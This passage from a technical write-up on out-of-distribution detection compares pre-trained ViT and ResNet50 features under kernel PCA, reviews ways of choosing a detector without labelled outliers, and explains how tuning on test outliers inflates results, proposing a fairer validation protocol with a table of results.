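Pre-trained features can bring in information from outside the ID data. Kun Fang and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 that was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many categories of plants and animals, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. With the Nyström version, it has an FPR95 of 4.20% on iNaturalist, compared with 38.61% for the standard ResNet50, but 53.17% on Textures, compared with 13.16%. The networks also differ in architecture and image size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, but it does show that two networks for the same ID dataset can do poorly on very different OOD data. A kernel fitted on the ViT's features uses "ID data alone" only in a loose sense, because the features also reflect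 ImageNet-21K.

### Selecting a detector without labelled outliers

The theory doesn't establish how well selection works on typical datasets. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) tested seven internal strategies, which evaluate a detector using only the unlabelled data and its outlier scores, on 39 detection tasks and 297 candidate models built from eight detectors with various settings.

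None of the strategies was practically useful. The models they selected did only about as well as a state-of-the-art detector with randomly chosen settings.

This result is discouraging for choosing a kernel from unlabelled data, but the task was harder than fitting γ because it involved choosing a detector and its settings together, without class labels. Choosing only a width can be much easier. On random polygons, the peak and mean criteria came close to the best possible F1 score, although other width rules did badly on the real datasets of Trittenbach and colleagues. Neither study tested a kernel on a classifier's features, where the labels have already shaped the distances.

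Chosen OOD test sets can never cover everything that isn't ID, so D'Angelo and Henning propose a different check that needs no outliers. They treat the model's uncertainty as an energy function, draw random inputs from the low-uncertainty regions and compare them with the training data. If the kernel is suitable, the two should look alike. The periodic kernel would fail this check, because the samples would also include inputs many periods away from the data.

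The check has two difficulties as a way of choosing a kernel. First, drawing such samples is simple in one or two dimensions but hard for images. Second, comparing the samples with the training data requires a measure of discrepancy, and the suggested measures, such as MMD, are themselves kernel-based, so the user has to choose another kernel to judge the first.

### How tuning on the test outliers distorts a comparison

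Researchers who have the OOD test sets can avoid all these difficulties by trying many values of γ on them and reporting the best result. That result overstates how well the detector will work for anyone who doesn't know which OOD inputs to expect.

The two-team example shows how large the effect can be. If the test contains only Team A's outliers, tuning the lengthscales on them gives an FPR95 of 14.9%, while someone who doesn't know the shift and keeps the lengthscales equal gets 22.9%. The eight-point advantage comes entirely from knowing the shift, and it grows to about 69 points with 100 features. Using more test images from the same shift would still give 14.9%, so a small error bar doesn't rule out this advantage.

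The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the FPR95 values of the settings a researcher tries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the best of 10 will be 4.6 points below the mean, and the best of 100 will be 7.5 points below it. A method that gets 100 attempts will therefore appear almost three points better than one that gets 10, even if the two are equally good. This difference is half the gain that Kun Fang and colleagues reported from fitting the Nyström kernel.

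Test-set tuning can distort a comparison in either direction. If only the hand-set kernel is tuned this way, the comparison understates the value of learning, because the learned kernel has to beat a baseline fitted to the test data. If both are tuned this way and the learned method has more settings, such as its learning rate, stopping time and number of inducing points, it may benefit more, and the comparison would then overstate the value of learning. KPCA also has several settings, and Kun Fang and colleagues plot the effect of each with the others fixed. This can miss the best combination, because the best γ may change with the other settings.

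### What a fair protocol requires

A fair comparison needs validation outliers that are separate from the test outliers. Different images from the same OOD dataset are not enough, because they share the same type of shift. Even different datasets may not be enough. For example, SUN and Places both contain scenes, so tuning γ on SUN in effect tunes it on the kind of input found in Places.

The four ImageNet OOD sets can be grouped into three types: plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Researchers could tune on one type and test on the other two, repeating this for each type. The results for the contrastively trained ResNet50 show what would happen if tuning only chose between the RFF and Nyström versions. The last two columns give the average FPR95 on the types not used for tuning.

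| Validation outliers | Version chosen | FPR95 of chosen version | FPR95 of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals | Nyström | 24.50 | 34.94 |
| Scenes | Nyström | 15.69 | 16.92 |
| Textures | RFF | 39.40 | 18.63 |

Validating on plants and animals or on scenes selects the version that works better on the unseen outlier types, though only narrowly for scenes. Validating on textures selects the worse version, by more than 20 points. Choosing validation outliers means assuming which outliers the detector will meet in deployment, and results from a single validation set can depend heavily on which set the researchers used.

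Each method should also get the same tuning budget, counted over all its settings, not just the kernel's. Researchers should state whether they matched the number of attempts or the computing time, because these give different budgets when one method needs a training run for each attempt and the other needs only a new PCA. After tuning, they should fix every setting, including the retained variance, before they look at the test outliers.

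A method that selects its kernel from ID data alone can go through the same test without the validation outliers. Its other settings must then come from ID data too.
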